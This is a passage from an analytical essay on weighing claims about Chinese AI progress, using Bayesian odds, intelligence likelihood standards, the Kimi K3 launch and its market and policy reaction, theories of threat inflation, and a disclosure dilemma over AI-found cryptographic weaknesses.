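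| The search finds no large site | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Beijing denies the story | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The denial gets crossed out. The small commercial site fits the evidence best, although the newspaper never considered it. The search is the only evidence against the hidden site. The table also helps in choosing what to check next. If the man can produce payslips from the cooling firm, it becomes much less likely that the plan was never carried out. The payslips would not help to distinguish a large site from a small one, but an invoice for the cooling equipment would, because the equipment's capacity has to match the heat from the chips.

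ACH is popular with governments. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) notes that an American primer from 2009 and a British defence handbook from 2013 both recommend it. Results from experiments have been less favourable. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had no such training and used no set technique. Their probabilities were also less coherent, meaning that they followed basic rules less closely, such as adding up to 100% across all the possibilities.

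Dhami and colleagues examined the same experiment in more detail and found that the ACH group made less use of base rates. The method has no obvious place for them. It also doesn't account for how strongly a piece of evidence supports an explanation, so it departs from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much more likely than others. This was the case with the smelter, where the hidden site began at 2%. If the search had found nothing to contradict the hidden site, it would have tied with the small one in the table, even though small data centres are far more common.

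Real evidence is less certain than the numbers in that experiment, which analysts could take as accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. ACH did not make the participants' probabilities more coherent. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the table used in ACH and found that its usual layout did not reduce confirmation bias either.

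These experiments used short, artificial problems that came with a complete list of explanations, so they could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss. The Hunter Alpha sleuths needed that kind of help. It therefore seems reasonable to use the table to find rival explanations and useful evidence, but to work out the probability separately with odds.

Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the answers of several analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. A newsroom or small office can do the same with a spreadsheet if people write down their estimates before discussing them.

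### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies share a standard for reporting such judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, keep information separate from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain why a judgement has changed. It also defines the words analysts use to express probability.

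| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |

On this scale, the smelter site is "very unlikely" after the leak and has "almost no chance" after the failed search. A reader who counted the leak three times would have called it "very likely".

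The words are still imprecise. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, and "remote" covers both 1% and 5%, although a danger at 5% is five times as probable as one at 1%. The directive has no word for a claim with one chance in 200, because its scale starts at 1%. A number avoids these problems, and an analyst who dislikes false precision can give a range.

The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence is how well supported that judgement is, which depends on the quality and quantity of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone handed a strange coin by a conjuror might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change that estimate.

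Analysts must not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers would confuse them. A report on the smelter might therefore read: "It is very unlikely that the site exists. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on one memo by an unknown writer and on a guess about how common such sites are." Low confidence means that the estimate could change a lot if somebody produced the electricity bills, not that the site probably exists.

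The rule grew out of failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used terms of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress ordered regular checks on how well the agencies expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 the first version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence and give reasons for it.

Public statements often fall short of this. For example, the agencies behind the September advisory on distillation called it "likely" that the Chinese government knew. On the directive's scale, that means a 55% to 80% chance, but the agencies did not say whether they were using that scale, how confident they were or what evidence they had. A reader can reasonably treat "likely" as the agencies' opinion and ask for their confidence level and evidence.

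### A checklist for a published claim

1. Write down the narrowest version of the claim that somebody could prove wrong, with a place, a size and a date if possible.
2. Before reading the details, give that version a prior, as a range with a low and a high figure.
3. Find the first source, and count everything that goes back to it as one piece of evidence.
4. List at least three other explanations, including an honest mistake and one that nobody has mentioned yet.
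5. For each piece of evidence, estimate how likely it would be under each explanation. Cross out whatever fits them all.
6. Find out who has looked for the programme, and what share of such programmes their search would have found.
7. Multiply the odds twice, once from the low prior and once from the high one. If the answers lie far apart, say so.
8. Give the probability in one sentence, and the confidence and the reasons for it in another.
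9. Name the document, test or witness that would change the answer most, and set a date to check whether it has turned up. Look again at old cases too before using them as precedents, in case somebody has solved them since.

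## How a claim grows into alarm

A claim with an 11% chance of being true can still shape a law, because the people who draft the law rarely see that estimate. They hear the claim from a witness at a hearing, who read it under a headline that an editor had shortened to fit. Each person repeats the claim but leaves out some of the doubts, because the doubts take more space to state than the claim does.

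### From first report to policy

Suppose Washington took up the smelter story before anyone had searched the province. The claim might change like this:

| Stage | Invented wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | An unnamed company has installed 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its model "should surpass all foreign systems" | Nothing yet |
| Headline | "China hides AGI project in old smelter" | The company, and the fact that the result is only a forecast |
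| Official comment | "We have been concerned about this for some time" | Whether "this" means the smelter or Chinese AI in general |
| Hearing | "We now know that Beijing has a secret AGI programme" | The memo, its unknown writer and Beijing's denial |
| Law | "Congress finds that China is ahead in a secret race to AGI" | The date, and any test that could show the finding to be wrong |

A claim can grow into alarm along this chain without anyone lying. The editor has room for about eight words in the headline. The official can't discuss classified files, so he describes how serious the claim would be if it were true. The senator has five minutes for questions and would rather ask what America should do. The drafters of the law cite the hearing, which lets reporters cite the law.

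Real hearings show a similar shift. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI to American values and that several senators then made the same link. One witness, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against adopting regulations like China's. When a discussion starts with such a warning, people take the rivalry for granted and have little time to ask how far China has got.

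People also quote figures without saying what they cover. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A listener would need to know whether the comparison included private companies, since they account for most American spending on AI.

By the time the claim reaches policy, it may have become a premise that nobody argues for. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Companies had encouraged this view when the government asked for their advice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's submission likewise described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy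 decisions.

### Kimi K3 from launch to sanctions threat

The alarm over Kimi K3 is easier to follow than most because the model was public and its maker had stated its limits. Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and wrote in the second paragraph of its launch post that the model's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Moonshot also claimed that K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol and two other American models. Laurie Chen (2026) explained in the Reuters report *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that this referred to optimising GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Fortune (2026) repeated the claim without mentioning that it was limited to this task. Its readers could easily have concluded that K3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol in general, which Moonshot had just denied.

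The price claim also changed as it was retold. O'Brien's Associated Press story, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (2026), cited bank analysts who put K3's price at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote that K3 "appears to be catching up" with the best American models, but the headline in Fortune described it as "just as good and half the price". Artificial Analysis had measured the cost of completing a task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only about 10%. Both comparisons may be right, because a model with cheaper tokens can use more of them. A few days later, a technology specialist said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that Chinese models cost a tenth as much as frontier American models.

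Estimates of China's lag shrank fastest. In *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, the newsletter writer Alberto said that experts used to put the lag at six to nine months. He said it was now "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days". He warned that Moonshot had an incentive to inflate its scores, but thought independent testers mostly agreed with them. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put Moonshot's model at least four months behind the frontier and guessed six.

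#### The market reaction

Shares fell around the world on Friday 17 July, the day after the launch. The figures below come from NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) and a Vedomosti report based on Bloomberg.

| Market or company | Fall on 17 July |
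|---|---|
| S&P 500 (American shares) | 1% |
| Nasdaq (mostly American technology shares) | 1.4% |
| Nvidia | more than 2% |
| Japanese market | 4% |
| South Korean and Taiwanese markets | more than 6% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | about 9% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese rival of Moonshot | 16% |
| Z.ai, another Chinese rival | 28% |

The biggest losers in the table are Chinese. Investors seem to have worried less about China beating America than about a cheaper competitor taking business from other AI companies, and its customers needing fewer expensive chips. If they had only been worried about America losing, they probably would not have sold Z.ai.

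K3 was one of several pieces of bad news. Oil prices were rising, and reports of a delayed AI model had hurt Google's parent company, Alphabet. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that an index of chip shares fell about 10% over the week. NBC Palm Springs reports that a major chip index fell 1.6% on the Friday. If the two reports mean the same index, most of the loss came before Friday, and some of it probably came before anyone had seen K3.

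#### The official reaction

Politicians used K3 to support arguments they were already making. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI until March, called the model worrying and blamed American politicians who were banning data centres, adding state regulations and seeking powers to license advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*. Mowshowitz complained that people respond to such episodes by arguing that America should sell China more computing power, which he considers the opposite of the right lesson.

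Chinese state media presented the same model as a triumph. On 20 July the Global Times published an editorial, reprinted as People's Daily's *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), that credited K3 to a distinctly Chinese approach. It cited K3's first place in a web design ranking and quoted praise from foreign journalists. Much of that praise was based on Moonshot's own announcement, so the editorial was partly repeating a Chinese company's claims to Chinese readers as if they were the world's judgement.

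On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The same day, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering sanctioning the company and adding it to a trade blacklist, as AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports. By 23 July President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models.

The State Department had been more measured in April. In a cable about distillation that Reuters saw, its diplomats wrote that copied models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but don't match the full performance of the originals. If they were right, a distilled K3 was less of a threat than its scores suggested. People largely overlooked this point in July, when they were alarmed by both the scores and the alleged theft.

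#### The checks

NIST published the joint British and American test of K3 on 23 July, a week after the launch and a day after Bessent's threat. The test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far K3 got towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

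In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it was a real danger to small, poorly defended networks. These results fell well short of "just as good", though they concern only hacking and don't contradict K3's high scores in web design. They fitted the British institute's earlier finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

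Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. The Korea Times explains that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken it. K3 itself had not become worse. The first ranking may still have been right, but anyone who took third place as a lasting shift in power was hasty. A rank also doesn't show how far apart the models are, since third place could mean one point behind the leader or twenty.

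#### What was new about K3

Most of what K3 appeared to reveal was already public. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored close to the best American models. The American company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, had acknowledged building one of its products on Moonshot's earlier K2.5. Mowshowitz noted that K3's preliminary score on a combined index of AI capability was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The calculation was unofficial, but it suggests that someone extending the line in June would have expected a model about this good.

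K3's size was a better reason for surprise. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 75% more than the largest Chinese models before it, though Reuters had already reported that MiniMax was working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot had also come first in the web-design ranking, ahead of the American companies, which few people would have predicted. The company had not disclosed which chips it used, so outsiders could reasonably ask whether it had more or better hardware than they thought.

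As with DeepSeek's R1, none of this required a hidden programme.

### What makes the alarm grow

Secrecy makes a claim hard to correct because outsiders can't check it. Testers were able to assess K3's hacking skills in a week because they had the model. Nobody can run such a test on a model that may not exist, and a denial by the accused government settles little. Partial secrecy has a similar effect. Because Moonshot had said nothing about its hardware, it was poorly placed to answer the charge that it had used restricted chips.

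Officials who want money or authority have a reason to stress the danger. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer presents the increase as part of the race with China, but AI also became far more capable over those years, so the Pentagon would probably have raised its request even without a Chinese rival.

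Journalists need something new, and surprise makes an ordinary improvement look new. The Verge's *America needs to stop getting shocked by Chinese AI* collected examples of this after K3. The Associated Press wrote that the model had taken the industry by surprise, and Bloomberg called it a "surprise breakthrough", 18 months after DeepSeek's R1 caused the same reaction. O'Brien's story did quote an analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction very similar to the one to DeepSeek, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed the quote.

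Investors can't wait for a claim to be checked, because others may sell first, so even those who doubt the story have reason to sell quickly. But the resulting fall in share prices then looks like independent evidence that the story is important, and it gives reporters a figure to cite the next day. In January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply after DeepSeek's release and soon recovered when OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced enormous new investments. Share prices reflect investors' fears about future profits, so they can't be used to measure how capable a model is.

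Chinese and American companies both profit from alarm. When Moonshot launched K3, it was seeking $2 billion from investors at a valuation of about $30 billion, and it later told them that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. Reports that it had caught up with America helped it attract investors. American companies usually want something from their own government, and researchers have studied how they ask for it.

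### Research on how industry uses the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge University, has written the best-known criticism of the idea that America and China are racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He then worked with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on a paper about how the technology industry has used the narrative. Liu set out much of the paper's argument in the Transformer article.

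Their method is historical. They trace public statements about the race since 2017, in testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to government, and place them next to what the speakers wanted at the time. Liu adds interviews with specialists on Chinese policy. The examples include:

| Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, before the Senate in 2018 | No rules that would slow American work on such things as facial recognition |
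| A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, in 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, in 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests |
| OpenAI, in its advice on the 2025 Action Plan | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
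| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Tighter limits on China's access to chips |
| Nvidia | Fewer limits on selling chips abroad |

OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. In the last two rows, Anthropic and Nvidia used the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies, and two presidents did much the same. Biden's officials tried to win by keeping advanced chips from China, while several of Trump's advisers think America wins when the world runs on American technology. Since the rivalry is used to support both sides, it can't settle the dispute, so readers need to look at the evidence on chips or safety tests.

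The companies' own accounts suggest the argument works. Responsible Statecraft reported in 2024 that the investor Marc Andreessen had described officials who favoured regulating AI until he mentioned China, and then wanted American companies to win. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, also finds that Washington's plans to adopt AI widely and clear the way for new infrastructure were similar to what companies were lobbying for.

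Historical evidence of this kind shows who used the argument and who stood to gain more clearly than it shows whether the argument changed the result. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive was warning about China, but it also had a product that the armed forces wanted. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he objected publicly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of use. The method also selects cases in which somebody mentioned China. A study that counted how often lobbyists succeeded with and without the argument would be more convincing.

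The researchers' funding deserves as much attention as the companies' profits. Liu discloses that Transformer, which Hashim edits, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. A funder worried about AI disasters might welcome an attack on companies that oppose safety rules. But an author who only wanted to please the funder would have left out the foundation's own involvement. Liu names it among those who seem to have shaped Biden's strategy, through its grants to two research institutes and to a scheme that placed AI specialists in government. It had also given OpenAI $30 million.

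Readers can double-count sceptics just as easily as alarmists. Hashim was also the expert Responsible Statecraft interviewed about lobbyists and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's two papers and on Garrison Lovely's criticism of the congressional commission. Someone who read all of these might think many researchers had reached the same view independently.

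Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is strongest when applied to the Chinese state. Liu points out that the government's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that in its latest five-year plan it promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The conclusion fits Chinese companies less well, since several openly pursue AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a narrower version, that the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies based in America. This version is easier to defend, because those companies spend far more than anyone else.

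### Alarm in Beijing

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

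Chen Yixin had good grounds for his claim about capability. British and American testers had found that the best American models could use a known flaw to take over a target about half the time. But he inferred a danger to China from this capability without any evidence of an attack or a plan for one. American officials do the same when they treat a strong Chinese model as proof of hostile intent.

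The usual incentives were also present. Chinese experts could not test Mythos themselves. The minister runs an agency that gains influence when leaders worry about foreign threats. His first concern was the political risk that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. He attacked American technology controls and closed models but did not mention China's own hacking operations. The internet regulator issued a new version of its AI safety framework the next day.

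His article also became less precise in the retelling. The Korea Times shortened the two models' names to Claude and GPT, which most readers know as ordinary chatbots. On the day the article appeared, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A Chinese official looking for evidence of American intentions could have quoted that line, although Trump didn't mention hacking China in it.

Officials in each country also distrust the other side's warnings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that China worries "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology. That worry makes it harder for Chinese officials to accept a genuine American warning.

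Chinese military researchers have a more specific fear, that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Chris Buckley of The New York Times found this concern when he reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, and *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his report. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed. China's deterrent works only if enough of its warheads would survive a first strike.

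The most striking number in the report, 90 seconds, comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, who wrote that America "could compress" its nuclear decision-making from between 15 and 30 minutes to that length or less. Someone could easily retell this as "The American military can now find and strike our missiles in 90 seconds." That would be wrong, because the researchers described a possibility, and it concerned how fast Americans might decide, not whether they can find a missile launcher in the mountains.

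The headline also attributes the fear to China's military as a whole, though a study by military researchers doesn't necessarily reflect the views of its commanders. Former officials and Chinese academics did tell The New York Times that Beijing takes the problem seriously. China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and analysts widely expect it to have around 1,000 warheads by 2030. The researchers' fear makes that expansion easier to understand, though many Americans see the silos as a threat.

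The two alarms can therefore reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel forced to race if the American story about a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Liu reports a small example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

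### Theories of threat inflation

Political scientists developed the idea of threat inflation mainly to explain American policy after 2001. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on the subject, define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify. Their definition requires intent, so an honest mistake doesn't count. That makes it hard to apply, because outsiders seldom know whether a speaker believes the claim.

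Chaim Kaufmann had offered a more practical test in 2004, in an article on how the Bush administration sold the invasion of Iraq. He looked for four features in the claims themselves:

1. They go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
2. They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
3. They apply a double standard, accepting weak evidence for the threat and rejecting better evidence against it.
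4. They are circular, as when a rival's hostility proves that it has weapons and the weapons prove that it is hostile.

The claim that K3 had closed the gap to zero has the first feature, since independent estimates put the gap at several months. The second fits less well, because the people who assumed the worst about K3's ability, price, training and chips were different people with different interests, and some of them may have been right. The third appears whenever someone trusts Moonshot's scores but dismisses its account of how it trained the model, though both come from the same company. An example of the fourth would be arguing that China must be hiding a better model because it wants to dominate, and that its secrecy shows it wants to dominate.

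Kaufmann also asked why public debate had failed to correct the claims about Iraq. He blamed the president's control of intelligence and his authority on foreign policy, a weak response from the press and the opposition, and the shock of the September 2001 attacks. These conditions hardly applied to K3. Outsiders had the model, independent testers published their results, and critics were mocking the panic within days. A claim about a secret Chinese model would be much more like the Iraqi case, because the government would control nearly all the evidence.

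His first test depends on finding disinterested experts, which is difficult in AI. Companies employ many of the people who understand the best models, and a few foundations fund a large share of the rest. A reader may have to settle for experts whose interests oppose each other. For example, if Nvidia and Anthropic agreed on how many chips China had, that would be stronger evidence than either company's claim alone.

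Thrall and Cramer group the explanations for threat inflation by cause: the uncertainty every state faces about its rivals, domestic politics, psychology, and shared ideas about who the enemy is. Several can operate at once. Lobbying for contracts belongs to domestic politics, but fear that a hidden American model could disable China's power grid can arise without any lobbying. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, examines shared ideas about the enemy. It reviews academic and policy writing that compares today's rivalry with the US-Soviet one, and discusses numerous ways to challenge the comparison. A reader who already thinks of China as the new Soviet Union will find a story about a secret programme easier to believe.

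Experiments have shown that how a threat is framed can change opinions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and gave randomly chosen groups different short texts about AI. Those who read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperating with China than with spending more to stay ahead of it. Shana Gadarian reported in 2010, partly from an experiment about terrorism, that worried people were more likely to adopt the foreign policy views in a news story if it combined threatening information with powerful pictures. Both studies measured survey answers, so they can't show how legislators would behave. They suggest that a warning can push people towards competition or cooperation, depending on whether it presents the rival or the race as the danger.

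### When alarm is reasonable

Alarm about an unlikely threat can still make sense, as insurance does, when a missed threat would cost much more than a false alarm.

Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, *L* the loss from ignoring a real threat, and *p* the probability that the threat is real. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when

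*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose missing a hidden programme would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Action is then worthwhile if the probability that the programme exists is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The smelter claim was above this threshold after the leak (11%) and below it after the failed search (2.4%). If a miss would be 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%, and action would be worthwhile even after the search. An official who demands action on a claim that is probably false may therefore be reasoning well.

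He would not be justified in telling the public that the claim is probably true. The decision should take into account how large the loss could be, but the probability has to come from the evidence. Someone who raises the probability because the danger is serious counts the danger twice. The honest statement is "This is unlikely, but we should prepare for it", although it makes a weaker headline.

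The formula also depends on two guesses that advocates tend to make in their own favour. They may assume that their policy would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold in the first example rises from 4.8% to about 9%. They may also leave out part of the cost of a false alarm. Weaker safety rules, lost trade and a rival's response all belong in *C*. If China started a programme because America had reacted to one that did not exist, the false alarm would have caused the loss it was meant to prevent.

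Chinese planners can use the same formula. If they miss a threat, they could lose their nuclear deterrent, so a small chance that American AI can find their missiles may justify building more. Both governments could reason correctly from what they know and still make each other less safe.

### Signs of amplification

No single sign proves that a claim is false, but several together are a good reason to go back to the first report.

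- The verbs get stronger without new evidence. "Hopes to" becomes "will", and "could" becomes "can".
- A company's name gives way to a country's. "Moonshot has released a model" turns into "China has caught up".
- One good result stands for general ability, as when a win on GPU kernels became a win over GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The numbers lose their units. "Half the price" means little until somebody says whether it is per token or per task.
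- The reaction becomes the evidence. The reporter describes falling shares and worried senators at length, and the tests in a sentence.
- Everybody is surprised, but nobody says what they had expected. A real surprise should contradict a forecast that somebody can find.
- The remedy is older than the threat. If a speaker wanted the same contract, tariff or exemption last year, the new claim probably did not persuade him that it was needed.
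- People with opposite aims all cite the claim, and none of them spends much time on whether it is true.
- No result would count against it. A good Chinese model shows that China is ahead, and a poor one shows that it is hiding the best.
- The correction comes later and reaches fewer people. It helps to search for the claim again after a month, with the word "test" or "ranking" added.

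## Deciding what to disclose and how to respond

Suppose an American official has the smelter memo and a classified intercept in which a manager at the company complains about the cooling. She still thinks the site probably doesn't exist. She has to decide whom to tell and how to respond. These decisions are linked because Congress or an ally will want a reason before paying for a precaution.

### The disclosure dilemma

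*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a problem governments often face when they know that another state is breaking a rule and want others to act. Publishing the evidence would persuade the others, but it would also show the target how the government got it. In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages to justify bombing Libya, and the Libyans reportedly changed their codes.

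How much a disclosure reveals about intelligence methods depends on what the target already knows. In October 1962, American diplomats at the United Nations showed aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. This revealed little about American methods, since the Soviets had shot down an American spy plane two years earlier and knew what its cameras could do.

Carnegie and Carson studied one way round the dilemma, giving the evidence to an international body that can keep it secret. Their main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the agency improved its ability to receive and protect intelligence from member states. Carnegie and Carson found that members then shared more and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The Cold War ended at about the same time, so the fall is harder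 to attribute to the reform. They also point out a drawback, which is that states with good intelligence can influence whom the agency investigates by choosing what to pass on, and the public can't check their choices.

The official has four main options.

| Option | Who can check the claim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the evidence | Anyone | The target learns how she got it |
| Publish only the conclusion | Almost nobody | Sceptics have no reason to believe it |
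| Share the evidence with allies or an international body | A few experts | Leaks, and suspicion from everyone left out |
| Approach the rival privately | The rival | The rival gains time to hide things |

Sharing evidence in confidence partly worked in February 1993, when the IAEA's board looked at American satellite pictures of North Korea in a closed meeting. The board was convinced and demanded an inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, so an official with evidence about a hidden programme would have to rely on allied agencies.

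A private approach gives the rival a chance to stop without losing face or to offer an innocent explanation, but it may achieve nothing. In November 2021, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow and told Russian officials that Washington knew about their preparations to invade Ukraine. Russia invaded three months later.

The official can combine these options. If the intercept identifies the smelter, the official can buy and publish commercial satellite pictures of it. Readers would get evidence they could check, and the company might never learn that someone was listening to its calls. This works only if the pictures would persuade someone who had not read the intercept.

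### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, the companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, shared the evidence with it in confidence, and consulted it on what to disclose.

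They also told the public what to do. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that NIST, the American standards agency, chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

Their dilemma differs from the one Carnegie and Carson describe. An intelligence agency usually hides evidence to protect its source, but here the evidence itself is dangerous, because anyone who read the method could use it against systems that have not yet switched. The companies also can't reverse publication, but if they wait, they can still publish later.

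Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings, when the danger was smaller. In July, the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how its Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify, because it only speeds up an attack. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

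On 30 November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers concluded within days that it was no practical threat. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. He could judge this because the papers were public. The December findings were secret, so outsiders could not assess them in the same way.

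A researcher who can break a code can prove it without revealing the method by breaking a public example, such as one of the large numbers that RSA Laboratories published from 1991 as a factoring challenge. But this would also show attackers where to look, and if the weaknesses the researcher has found fall short of a full break, there may be no such simple way to demonstrate them.

#### What officials confirmed

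The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies spoke first, announcing on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

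These statements are compatible, though they sounded contradictory. A threat can be immediate for a few valuable targets without being widespread. It can also be years away and still urgent, because spies are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's paper of 30 November. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter, beyond the reach of criminals.

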